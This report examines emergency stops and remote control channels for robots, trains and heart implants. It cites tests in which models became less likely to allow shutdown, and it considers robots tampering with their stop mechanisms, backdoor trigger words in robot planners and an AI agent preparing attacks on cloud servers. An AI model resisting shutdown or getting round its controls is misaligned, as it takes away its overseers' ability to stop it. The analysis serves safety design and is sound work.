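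If the model judges whether each stop message is genuine, it will refuse some genuine ones. Suppose a fleet receives 1,000 stop messages, of which 10 are forged, and the model rejects 90% of the forgeries and 2% of the genuine commands. It prevents 9 wrongful stops but refuses about 20 genuine commands. These numbers are invented, but when forgeries are rare, the model will generally refuse more genuine commands than forged ones. A determined attacker can also keep rewording a forgery until the model accepts it.

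Developers already rank the system prompt, a standing instruction that users normally don't see, above anything the user types. This ranking doesn't guarantee obedience. Perez cites tests in which most models became less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other goal. A fixed penalty for disobeying is not enough, because a task worth 1,001 points would justify a penalty of 1,000. In the proposed scheme, the model must never block a commanded shutdown or cause one that nobody commanded. The scheme does not establish whether a command is genuine, so a forged command that the model accepts would have the same priority as a real one.

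Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to be interruptible only by methods its designers specify, and they mention a digitally signed message as one possibility. Ordinary software can check the signature before the message reaches the model, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is.

### Putting the final stop outside the model

Once ordinary software has verified a stop command, there is little reason to let the model decide whether to carry it out. Perez points out that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into action. Whoever controls that program can cut the model's connection or revoke its access to accounts, whatever the model produces. In a robot, the equivalent is a controller or circuit between the model and the motors. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the AI system cannot alter, disable or get around.

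A stop mechanism outside the model is also less likely to fail at the same time as the model. If a robot is dangerous because its model has misinterpreted the scene, or because someone has planted a hidden trigger in it, the model's decision about whether to stop is also unreliable.

A stop that works outside the model is also easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model ignores fewer than one stop message in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 trials with no failures. The result would still cover only messages and situations like those in the trials, and the testers would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. A simple circuit has far fewer states to check and stays the same when the model changes.

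A stop mechanism outside the model is still unreliable if the robot can interfere with it. A robot with arms could cover a button, and a model with broad access to the onboard computer might change the program meant to restrain it. The person deciding whether to press the button may also rely on information from the robot, so a separate camera or sensor is useful.

The model can still help the robot stop safely. A humanoid carrying a hot pan should put it down first if there is time, but a fixed stopping routine may not be able to do that. A designer could send the stop command to the model and to an outside controller at once, and give the model a second or two to put the pan down. The controller would then start the fixed routine, whether or not the model had finished. If a person were within reach of the robot, the controller would start the routine immediately.

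## How have remote stop and control channels been attacked?

A controller outside the AI model carries out a false stop command just as it would a real one, so it matters who can send it commands. Railways and chemical plants relied on such stop functions long before humanoid robots went on sale, and attackers have abused them in both industries. The flaws that security researchers have since found in robots often let an intruder do much more than stop them.

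### False stop signals on Polish railways

Railway staff in Poland can halt trains with radio-stop, a radio signal that triggers the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. According to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, the president of PKP PLK, which runs the network, credits the system with preventing many dangerous incidents. But the system uses analog radios and its signal is neither encrypted nor authenticated, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can stop trains.

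In late August 2023, people sent false stop signals to trains in several parts of Poland within a few days. The signals delayed more than 20 services in the northwest on the night of August 25, and three more signals halted trains in the northeast that Sunday morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Police arrested two men in the northeast the same day, one of them a police officer. By early Tuesday afternoon, another 25 passenger trains had stopped in four provinces, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

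Railway staff also reported hearing the Russian national anthem over their radios, and a deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilize the country before the October election. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish security news site, thought pranksters were more likely. It also rightly objected to the word "cyberattack", since nobody had hacked a system. But a foreign intelligence service could stop trains the same way, because the receiver on the train cannot tell who sent the signal.

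Accounts differ on how much harm the false stops did. The president of PKP PLK said that they happened fairly often but never affected safety, and that they delayed passenger trains by less than twenty minutes, sometimes by less than one. In a later case, Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been halting trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and said that he had risked a large-scale disaster (*Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, 2025).

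The operator had reason to reassure its passengers and the agency had reason to make the arrest seem important, but both may be right. Most false stops probably cause only delay, but an attacker can choose where and when the machine stops, so the record of accidental stops is a poor guide to the danger of an attack. The Wrocław case also shows how hard it can be to find someone who transmits briefly and then leaves. Several agencies worked together on it, yet the stops continued from March 2024 to April 2025.

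To fix the flaw, the railways have to replace radios along the tracks and in the trains. PKP PLK put the cost at about 200 million złoty, most of it for the train companies. It had planned to spread the work over many years but promised to go faster after the August incidents. A newer digital radio system, which PKP PLK says greatly reduces the risk of unauthorized alarms, was due to cover about 1,500 km of line by March 2026 (PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce*, 2026). The network is roughly 19,000 km long, so most of it presumably still depends on the old radios.

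### The brake link on American freight trains

A long American freight train carries a small radio unit on its last car that replaced the caboose and its crew. The unit reports the condition of the rear of the train to a second unit in the locomotive. It also applies the rear brakes when the locomotive commands it to, since braking from both ends helps to stop a long train.

*End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that the link between the two units relies on a checksum. Like the one in the Siemens humanoid cell, this checksum does not prove who sent a message. Someone within radio range could therefore send brake commands, which CISA warns could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. If so, one flaw in a stop channel could cause both a wrongful stop and a failure to stop. The flaw affects all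 versions of the protocol, and three manufacturers have confirmed that it affects their devices. CISA knows of no attack that has used it.

Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited with reporting the problem, says that an attacker with less than $500 of equipment could derail trains from far away or shut down the entire national railway. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, a CISA official replied that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialized equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that a widespread attack would take many people across the country.

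The official's reply is a good argument against a national shutdown, which nobody has come close to demonstrating. It is less convincing about an attack on a single train, because the men who stopped Polish trains did not need a large organization. The Polish signal was easier to imitate, however.

According to Smith, someone first reported the weakness in 2005 to the Association of American Railroads, the industry body that maintains the protocol. Smith found it independently in 2012 and spent several years trying to have it fixed. The association wanted proof from outside the laboratory, which was difficult to provide without endangering a train. The second researcher, Eric Reuter, presented the flaw at a hacker conference in 2018, but nothing changed. CISA published its advisory in July 2025, only after Smith had submitted his findings again.

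In April 2025, the association chose a new radio standard for the link, according to *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol* (2025), an announcement by Ondas, the company that led the standard's development. About 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 rear units need upgrading, and SecurityWeek reported that the work should begin in 2026. Until a train has the new equipment, its operator can do little. Siemens, one of the three manufacturers, has no software fix planned and offers no countermeasure for its devices, because the weakness is in the shared protocol. CISA's general advice to use firewalls and keep control systems off the internet does not help much against a radio command sent straight to the device.

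### Triton, an attack on a plant's shutdown system

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia gained the means to prevent emergency shutdowns, rather than cause unnecessary stops as the people who halted Polish trains did. Their malware, Triton, targeted the plant's safety controllers, which are separate from the computers that run the plant. These controllers shut the process down if pressure, temperature or another reading becomes dangerous. A controller outside the AI model would play the same role for a robot.

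FireEye, the security company that described the malware that December, found that the intruders had taken over a workstation from which engineers could reprogram the controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch that should have blocked such changes, but the plant had left it in the position that allows them. Someone who can reprogram a safety controller can shut the plant down at will or, more seriously, prevent the controller from responding to an emergency.

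A US indictment unsealed in March 2022 charges an employee of a Russian defense research institute over an intrusion into safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, and attributes two emergency shutdowns to it. The controllers run the same program on several processors and compare the results. When the comparison failed, they brought the process to its safe state. Schneider Electric corrected a flaw in the controllers' built-in software and told customers to keep the controller's key in the position that blocks changes.

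Triton shows a risk in the design recommended for robots, in which the final stop is outside the AI model. Separation protects the stop only if nobody can rewrite the separate controller remotely. The key switch was a good protection because an intruder on the network cannot turn it. But it also inconveniences engineers who need to make changes, and an engineer who leaves it set to allow changes removes the protection without any visible effect on the plant.

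### What would happen if many cars stopped at once

None of these attackers disabled thousands of machines at once. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates how that would affect traffic. The simulations assume that someone has disabled a share of the cars on a road, that those cars stop instantly wherever they are, and that all the other drivers try to go around them. The paper does not examine how an attacker would gain access to the cars.

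On a simulated three-lane road, traffic came to a complete standstill in about 85% of the runs. This percentage is not a forecast, because the runs covered every share of disabled cars from none to all. The standstill occurs when disabled cars happen to stop side by side across all the lanes, blocking the road, rather than building up slowly like an ordinary jam.

The chance of this can be calculated. Take a road of length *L* with ℓ lanes and *n* disabled cars in each lane, at random positions. A third car can pass between two disabled cars in neighboring lanes only if their centers are at least *s* = 14 meters apart. The chance that a given pair is too close is

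*q* = (*s*/*L*) × (2 − *s*/*L*).

To block the road, a chain of ℓ cars, one in each lane, needs every neighboring pair to be too close, which has probability *q*^(ℓ−1). There are *n*^ℓ possible chains, so the probability that at least one of them blocks the road is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(ℓ−1))^(*n*^ℓ).

On one kilometer of two-lane road with six disabled cars in each lane, *q* is about 0.028 and there are 36 pairs, which gives *P* = 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64%. Six cars per kilometer is less than 5% of the traffic in a bumper-to-bumper jam. The formula treats the chains as independent although they share cars, but Vivek and colleagues found that it matched their simulations closely, as well as recorded positions of real cars. For a one-kilometer road it gives these results:

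| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

A road with a single lane is blocked by any one disabled car.

The team then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometer of lane, the street network broke into pieces, and many intersections lost their route to a hospital or fire station. In medium traffic, reaching that density means disabling about 30% of all vehicles. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated a more than 40% chance that disabling all of one maker's cars at rush hour would break up the network, and a more than 95% chance with two makers.

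These are probabilities of gridlock given a successful attack. The imagined attack is extreme because it requires every car from the maker, including the old ones, to be online and vulnerable, and all of them to stop at the same time. The street model is also static and doesn't account for people pushing stopped cars to the curb or towing them away, so it probably overstates how long the city would remain blocked.

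In another way it understates the danger, because a city can be harmed well before its street network breaks up. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars in Manhattan, more than 95% of the streets stayed open on average, but in one random draw of 2,500 cars, over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were blocked. Far fewer robotaxis were stranded in the San Francisco blackout, and they still delayed an ambulance.

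The proposed remedy is to divide the cars among separate communication networks. If each of 20 networks served 5% of the connected cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking the city's streets into disconnected pieces. This works only if the networks are different enough, because networks that run the same software may share a flaw that lets an attacker break into all of them. Dividing the cars also doesn't help much against an attack that passes directly from one machine to the next, which researchers found to be possible with some robots.

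### Taking over Unitree's robots

The robots are made by Unitree, the Chinese company whose G1 humanoid worked in the Siemens cell. Researchers keep finding flaws in Unitree's machines partly because they can afford to buy them, so a long list of Unitree flaws does not show that its competitors are more secure.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, took apart a G1 humanoid robot and examined its software and network traffic. He reports in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) that the robot protects its configuration files with two layers of encryption, but the keys never change, so an attacker who has copied the files can decrypt them at any time. The robot also stayed connected to outside servers and sent them sound, images, and data on its surroundings and motors without telling its user.

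The first finding makes it easier to learn how the robot works, and the second is a serious breach of privacy, but neither amounts to hijacking the robot. To show what else might be possible, Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on the G1, and the agent mapped Unitree's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them. A hijacked robot could therefore be used to attack other systems. He also cites a review of humanoid security which found that no major attack on a humanoid had been publicly documented.

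A more dangerous flaw became public the same month. Unitree's robots, like many others, use Bluetooth to help a new owner connect them to Wi-Fi. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that all the affected robots had the same built-in secret for this connection, and that the software did not properly check the setup data it received. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), a nearby attacker could use these weaknesses to gain complete control of the operating system on Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and two of its four-legged robots.

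An attacker with that level of control can also replace the robot's software. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, though even a restart could make a walking humanoid fall. Makris warned that an attacker could also install hidden software that blocks later updates, preventing a fix.

The flaw was also "wormable", meaning that malicious software could copy itself from one robot to any other within Bluetooth range. An attacker would only have to be near the first robot. Bluetooth's short range therefore offers less protection than it seems to, at least where many robots of the same make work together or travel between sites.

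Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public in September, after the company stopped answering. Nine days later Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network.

### Flaws disclosed in 2026

In 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, also took over a G1 by Bluetooth, using different flaws and no password. One flaw was in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, even if they didn't own the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme gained control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, cameras and speakers. He also showed that the attack could spread from one robot to another, though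 he tested this on only two robots in one room.

This time Unitree responded quickly. It added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published his findings in August, and released new robot software on September 1 that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack. Laflamme has not tested the new software.

Shark's robot vacuums had a similar weakness on a much larger scale. Each vacuum proved its identity to the cloud service with a digital certificate, but a failure in authorization let it send commands to other people's vacuums in the same cloud region. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the necessary hardware, this also gave access to the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

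In one day, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in a single region, and about 674,000 of those devices gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. This roughly indicates how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, but nobody tried to command them, and there is no public evidence of criminal use. SharkNinja fixed the flaw in July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to do anything. The central control that put all the vacuums at risk also let the company fix them all at once, whereas the railroads have to replace 70,000 devices by hand.

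The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, has flaws that more directly affect who can stop it. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three of them, all in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. One let anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi network open its control page without logging in, then watch through its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another let an intruder join a session without the operator noticing. The third let an intruder disconnect the operator and prevent them from taking back control.

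An intruder could therefore stop the robot when it should keep running, or lock the operator out and prevent a necessary stop. A lockout is worse when the robot is walking among people, because the operator can see the danger but can no longer respond to it. Modern Robotics & A.I. quotes INCIBE as reporting no fix.

Flaws in robots often seem to be fixed slowly. On December 2, 2026, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. It has confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots, or about half, compared with 90% of those in AI software. An attacker could use 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this is not a count of accidents. The database covers only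 flaws that researchers published in the robots they chose to examine, so these shares do not describe robots in general.

An attacker might also get in through the AI model. In October 2026, researchers at Binghamton University described robot planners that misbehave when a planted trigger word appears. Authentication would not catch this, because the person who uses the word may be the robot's rightful owner.

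### An AI tool that finds the flaws

Robots used to have some protection in the fact that few people knew how to attack them. In March 2026, Alias Robotics and the security company IOActive published a test of whether an AI tool could supply that knowledge. They gave the tool access to three consumer robots and told it only their names. As IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) recounts, it found 38 flaws, 16 of them critical:

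- A robot lawnmower from Hookii used the same login details as every other mower in its fleet. Starting from one mower, the tool reached the maker's message server, found 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could command any of them.
- Hypershell's powered exoskeleton, which a person wears on the legs, accepted motor commands by Bluetooth without authentication from up to 70 meters away.
- A window-cleaning robot from HOBOT allowed strangers to turn off the suction that holds it to the glass, and to replace its software.

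Stopping some machines, such as the window-cleaning robot, can itself be an attack. Like a standing humanoid, the robot needs power to stay in a safe state, and without suction it may fall on someone below.

The study does not quite support IOActive's conclusion that the barrier of expertise "no longer exists". Specialists in robot security built the tool, and human operators guided it and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' cloud servers. The study did not compare these results with those of an amateur using the same tool or an expert working without it. The flaws were also basic, mostly missing or shared passwords, so they are little evidence of how the tool would do against a well-protected robot. Both companies sell security services and benefit from concern about the problem.

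But AI is clearly making software bugs easier to find. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, had found 11 of 21 known bugs, as well as new ones in widely used software. Robot makers cannot count on attackers being rare experts for much longer, if they still can.

Robot makers have been slow to respond to security flaws. In 2017, IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers, and four of the six companies it contacted replied. The following year, it demonstrated ransomware, malicious software that disables a machine until its owner pays, on two of SoftBank's robots. A 2026 study found the same kinds of flaws as in 2017. Hypershell told the researchers that it was not taking vulnerability reports.

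### How the cases compare in power and reach

The table lists the main cases in order of the power an attacker gains, from stopping a machine to steering it to rewriting its software. Within each level, the cases with the shortest reach come first.

| Case | Power | Reach | Real attack or demonstration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brake link | Stop, possibly brake failure | A train within radio range | Laboratory work only | New equipment, planned from 2026 |
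| Polish radio-stop | Stop | Trains within radio range | Real, many times | Digital radio on about 1,500 km of line |
| Exoskeleton | Drive the motors | One device within 70 m | Demonstration | None reported |
| Vision 60 | Steer, stop, lock out the operator | A robot whose Wi-Fi the attacker has joined | Demonstration | None reported |
| Lawnmower | Send commands | 267 mowers | Demonstration | None reported |
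| Shark vacuums | Steer, watch through the camera | Possibly hundreds of thousands | Demonstration on two vacuums | Cloud service fixed in July 2026 |
| Triton | Rewrite the safety controllers | One plant | Real | Software fix, key switch kept closed |
| Unitree, 2025 and 2026 | Rewrite the software | Robot to robot by Bluetooth | Demonstration | Updates announced in 2025, released in September 2026 |

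The two real attacks are far apart in this ordering. Radio-stop gave attackers the least power, but people used it repeatedly because it was easy. Triton required a long and skilled intrusion, probably by a state. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that how much power a flaw gives an attacker is a poor guide to how likely it is to be used.

Almost none of the robot flaws were in a stop function. Researchers got in through a Wi-Fi setup feature, a cloud account or a message server that the makers had provided for other purposes. Shark's owners would have been just as exposed if their vacuums had no remote stop. Removing the remote stop from a robot that keeps these other channels would therefore do little for its security. But a remote stop should not depend on these channels, because an attacker who takes one over can then block the stop as well as send it.

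### Would a button on the machine still have worked?

Whether the driver could still stop the train hardly matters in the Polish case, because the trains had already stopped. The drivers needed a quick way to establish that the signal was false. The question matters more for the freight trains, since CISA mentions brake failure, but the advisory does not cover whether the engineer could still stop the train from the locomotive.

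An attacker who controls a robot's main computer should not be able to override a remote stop that opens a circuit supplying the motors, as the one on the rescue robot Athena does. The attacker might be able to override a stop that only sends a message to that computer. The stop in the Siemens humanoid cell also relies on the G1's onboard computer. If that is the computer Laflamme took over, an attacker could make the robot ignore every stop command from the cell's safety controller, and the remaining option would be to cut the robot's power and let it fall.

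A button also stops only the machine it is on. If the attacker had sent out all 267 lawnmowers at once, people would have had to switch off each one by hand. The maker could have tried to stop the whole fleet remotely, but its command would probably have gone through the message server that the attacker had taken over.

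## How have implants balanced a doctor's access against an attacker's?

Anyone can switch off a robot lawnmower by hand, but a heart implant lies under the patient's skin. A doctor who needs to halt it must act from outside the body, and an attacker may be able to do the same.

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can do the same, and it also detects dangerously fast rhythms and ends them with rapid pacing or a large shock. Clinicians read and adjust both implants with a device called a programmer. Some implants communicate only over a few centimeters. Newer ones have a range of up to five meters, so doctors can adjust them during surgery without bringing the programmer into the sterile area, and the implants can send alerts through a monitor in the patient's home.

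The central difficulty in Denning, Fu and Kohno's *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (2008) is that a doctor and an attacker could use the same programming device. An attacker could take one from a hospital or buy one on eBay, and the implant could not distinguish an attacker from a doctor. AlTawy and Youssef noted in *Security Trade-offs in Cyber Physical Systems* (2016) that these devices usually had nothing to restrict their use to health professionals.

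A password would keep most strangers from controlling an implant, but in an emergency the doctor often wouldn't know it either. Surgeons cut and seal tissue with electric current, which a defibrillator can mistake for a dangerous rhythm. It may then deliver a shock that makes the patient jerk at a critical moment. A pacemaker can mistake the current for natural heartbeats and stop pacing, which may stop the heart of a patient who depends on it. *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found interference in 47% of operations within 15 cm of the implant, 7% of abdominal and pelvic operations, and none of those lower on the body. The surgical team may therefore need to change the implant's behavior at once, while the patient is unconscious and the clinic that has the password is closed or in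 another country.

### The magnet, a stop without a password

Clinicians already solve part of this problem by placing a strong magnet on the skin over the implant. Most pacemakers then pace at a fixed rate regardless of what the heart is doing, so interference cannot make them pause. Most defibrillators suspend their shocks but keep pacing. Neither device shuts down completely, because its safe state must preserve the pulse of a patient who depends on pacing.

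The magnet gives its user little power, since it cannot rewrite settings or read medical records, and its effect normally ends when the user removes it. But a defibrillator under a magnet will not treat a cardiac arrest, and Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis (2020) warn in *IMDfence* that an attacker could exploit this with a strong magnet on a crowded bus or train.

The response also varies more than a doctor in a hurry might expect:

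| Implant | What the magnet does |
|---|---|
| Most pacemakers | Fixed-rate pacing while the magnet is in place |
| Biotronik pacemakers on the factory setting | Fixed-rate pacing for ten beats, then normal operation |
| Medtronic's Micra, a pacemaker small enough to sit inside the heart | Nothing |
| Most defibrillators | No shocks while the magnet is in place |
| Biotronik defibrillators | No shocks for eight hours, then normal operation |
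| Abbott and Boston Scientific defibrillators | No shocks, unless a clinician has set the implant to ignore magnets |

*Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators* describes a setting on some Boston Scientific defibrillators that keeps shocks turned off after the magnet is removed. This makes the magnet's effect closer to a shutdown than a temporary stop, and a magnet that comes near by accident could leave the patient unprotected.

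Doctors also need to know whether the stop has worked. Many Boston Scientific defibrillators beep for as long as the magnet is in place. A Medtronic defibrillator that is working properly sounds a tone for only ten seconds, so if the magnet slips later in the operation, the surgical team may not notice.

Some heart implants are slow to respond to a magnet just after a session with the programmer ends. In *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, the German team of Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025) connected 15 defibrillators and 8 pacemakers from five makers to a heart simulator. They ended a session with the programmer, put a magnet over each implant and simulated a dangerous rhythm. Eight of the defibrillators responded to the magnet immediately. The seven from Biotronik did not respond for five to seven minutes and would have shocked the patient in the meantime. Two Medtronic pacemakers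 took a minute and a half to respond. The team knew of no earlier report of this difference from the makers or other researchers.

The researchers tested only one or two devices of each kind from most makers, all in a laboratory. But the delay matters to a surgical team that checks an implant just before an operation and then relies on the magnet. The eight-hour limit matters at the end of life, when doctors may use a magnet to spare a dying patient painful shocks. Somebody has to lift the magnet and put it back before the time runs out. Neither behavior is clearly wrong, because the same limit would protect a patient if everyone forgot about the magnet.

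### The 2008 demonstration

A magnet can only suspend treatment, but Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues showed in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008) that an attacker could do much more by radio. They studied one model of defibrillator, which went on sale in the United States in 2003 and communicated only at short range. With inexpensive homemade equipment close to the device, they obtained private information about the patient, changed the settings and made the defibrillator deliver a large shock, which can cause a fatal heart rhythm if it comes at the wrong time.

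They did this on a laboratory bench, not on a patient. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, judged the immediate risk to be low because of the short range, but they expected longer-range implants to be more exposed. In 2011 another team compromised an implant with a range of meters.

Halperin and colleagues also proposed three defenses that take no energy from the implant's battery. This matters because replacing a drained battery usually means surgery, and an attacker who cannot get past a security check might still drain the battery by forcing the implant to repeat it. The defenses run on energy harvested from the radio signal of whoever is trying to connect:

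1. A small module under the skin sends the programmer a challenge that only an authorized one can answer.
2. The module transmits a temporary key as sound, which a microphone on the patient's skin can pick up.
3. The module warns the patient with a sound and a vibration that someone is connecting.

The module has to sit about a centimeter below the skin, and emergency room staff would first have to find it. Another team later recovered the key from 0.9 meters away using an ordinary microphone, with a success rate above 99%. The warning doesn't block anything, and a patient who hears it may be incapacitated seconds later.

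A more drastic defense is to turn the radio off. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2013 that his doctor had ordered the wireless function of his defibrillator disabled in case an assassin tried to use it. A patient who does this loses remote alerts, one of the reasons for having a wireless implant.

### Other ways to let a doctor in

**Physical proximity.** Many researchers have tried to make the implant accept any programmer that is close enough. One design measures the distance with sound. The implant sends a challenge by radio, which arrives almost instantly, and the programmer answers with a sound. If the answer takes a time *t* to arrive and sound travels at speed *v*, then the programmer is at a distance

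*d* = *v* × *t*.

Sound travels through air at about 340 meters per second, so an answer sent from 10 cm away reaches the implant in 0.3 ms and one sent from 3 meters away takes about 9 ms. A distant attacker cannot make sound travel faster, but can use a radio signal to induce a current in the implant's sound receiver, which registers it as an answer sent by sound. Shielding the receiver would prevent this but complicate the implant. It would not protect against equipment hidden where patients pass close by, such as in a subway turnstile. Denning, Fu and Kohno thought proximity insufficient for this reason.

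A patient could carry the implant's emergency password on a card, a bracelet or even a tattoo. Cards and bracelets get lost in accidents, which locks the doctor out. A permanent password also becomes less secret each time another hospital reads it. A central database could issue temporary passwords instead, but staff would need a working connection and would have to identify a patient who may be unconscious. Some systems have "break-glass" codes, which override the normal rules and leave a record for later review, but staff are unlikely to remember a code they almost never use, especially in an emergency.

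Doctors can get access through the implant's maker, which can check who is asking, limit what they may do and keep a record. But contacting the maker takes time and needs a connection, possibly across a border. In one scheme that Siddiqi and colleagues describe, paramedics must register in advance with that implant's maker, so the scheme is little use to a patient who falls ill away from home.

Denning, Fu and Kohno proposed a wristband called a Cloaker. While the patient wears it, the implant communicates only with programmers that the wristband has approved. In an emergency, anyone can take the wristband off, and the implant then accepts any programmer. A lost wristband or a flat battery leaves the patient without its protection but never locks a doctor out.

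One version of the Cloaker uses a heartbeat signal, like the one that keeps the rescue robot Athena running. Losing the signal stops a robot but opens the implant to outside access, so an attacker who can block the signal can do much more than cause a wrongful stop. Denning, Fu and Kohno suggested sending the signals at unpredictable times and having the wristband sound an alarm if it detects the patient's pulse but gets no reply from the implant. More frequent signals let a doctor gain access sooner after removing the wristband, but they drain the implant's battery faster.

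A related design, the Shield, is a radio that the patient wears. It jams the implant's transmissions so that only the Shield can understand them, and relays messages between the implant and approved programmers. It needs no change to the implant, so it could protect people who already have implants. But an attacker with a powerful enough transmitter can overpower the jamming, and one with several antennas may recover the jammed messages. Jamming can also interfere with other equipment, which raises legal problems.

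**Keys from the pulse.** The time between two heartbeats varies slightly and unpredictably. If the implant and a device touching the patient measure the same beats, both can turn these variations into a secret key without ever transmitting it. A guard called IMD Guard takes the last four binary digits, or bits, of each of 43 intervals. The two devices compare one piece of information about each group of four to catch measurement errors. An eavesdropper may learn that piece, so they discard one bit per group, which leaves

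43 × (4 − 1) = 129 bits.

That is long enough for a strong key, although collecting it takes at least 43 seconds at 60 beats a minute. The pulse is not very secret, because researchers have estimated the intervals between beats from video of a person's face, in which the skin changes color slightly with each beat. The method also works least well when the patient's heart is malfunctioning. Another design, Heart-to-Heart, drops all its checks if the implant detects no pulse. A nerve stimulator would need new hardware to measure a pulse.

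### What a full set of checks costs

IMDfence, a design by Siddiqi and colleagues, requires a doctor to insert a personal smart card into the programmer and type a PIN. A hospital server checks the card and the programmer, then gives the programmer and the implant a temporary key. The implant also receives a list of what this user may do, so a nurse might be able to read data but not change the treatment.

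The card signs each command, and the implant stores the signatures of those that change its settings. If a patient is harmed, investigators can find out whose card signed the command. A dishonest doctor could try to overwrite the signature of a harmful command by sending harmless ones, but with 32 kilobytes set aside for signatures, that would take about 456 commands and look suspicious.

When there is no internet connection, a paramedic holds the programmer against the patient's skin. The implant creates a random key and sends it through the body as a weak current or ultrasound, then accepts only the commands paramedics are allowed to give. Siddiqi and colleagues assume that a conscious patient would push a stranger away, and that someone who can touch an unconscious patient has easier ways to do harm. AlTawy and Youssef had already noted, against this common argument, that an attack through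 an implant is harder to notice and trace than a physical assault.

The team tested the design on a low-power chip with a radio made for implants. They estimated a day's energy use, including a two-minute data transfer, from published figures for pacemakers.

| | No security | IMDfence with an encryption circuit | IMDfence in software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for one short session (millionths of a joule) | 16.6 | 108.3 | 217.9 |
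| Energy for a whole day (joules) | 16.60 | 17.69 | 19.89 |
| Delay in a short session (ms) | 2.17 | 15.73 | 58.99 |
| Program memory (kilobytes) | 16.50 | 24.72 | 26.98 |

An encryption circuit makes a short session take more than six times as much energy, but the daily total rises by only 6.57% because the implant rarely communicates. The implant's initial check of the programmer needs so little energy that the programmer's radio signal could supply it. Repeated false requests would then not drain the implant's battery.

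These results are good evidence that encryption itself is fast enough, since nobody would notice a delay of 14 ms. They don't include the time a paramedic would need to find the card, remember the PIN and locate the implant, which could easily be a thousand times longer. The full version also requires paramedics to connect their card and programmer to the server at the start of a shift. A simpler version for less critical implants leaves out the card, so it doesn't record who gave each command.

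### What patients and clinicians would accept

Two studies asked for the views of people who would have to live or work with such designs. In the patient study, Denning, Borning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants, whose average age was 68, at a Boston clinic. They showed each person mockups of eight designs and asked which they liked, disliked and would choose. Two people's ratings were too unclear to use.

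In *CPS* (2014), Denning, Kramer and colleagues' study of medical providers, 24 people attended three two-hour workshops and judged six designs from slides. Most were nurses or doctors, but only one was an emergency physician, and the group also included a venture capitalist and an employee of a device maker. The table shows numbers of people, converted from the published percentages.

| Design | Patients who liked / disliked it (of 11) | Providers who liked / disliked it (of 24) |
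|---|---|---|
| Guard wristband with a magnet alarm and automatic emergency call | 5 / 3 | 14 / 4 |
| Programmer that must touch the patient | 3 / 0 | 9 / 6 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and opens itself | 3 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| Central database of passwords | Not shown | 9 / 5 |
| Bracelet with an engraved password | 0 / 3 | 7 / 11 |
| Password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 / 3 | 4 / 13 |
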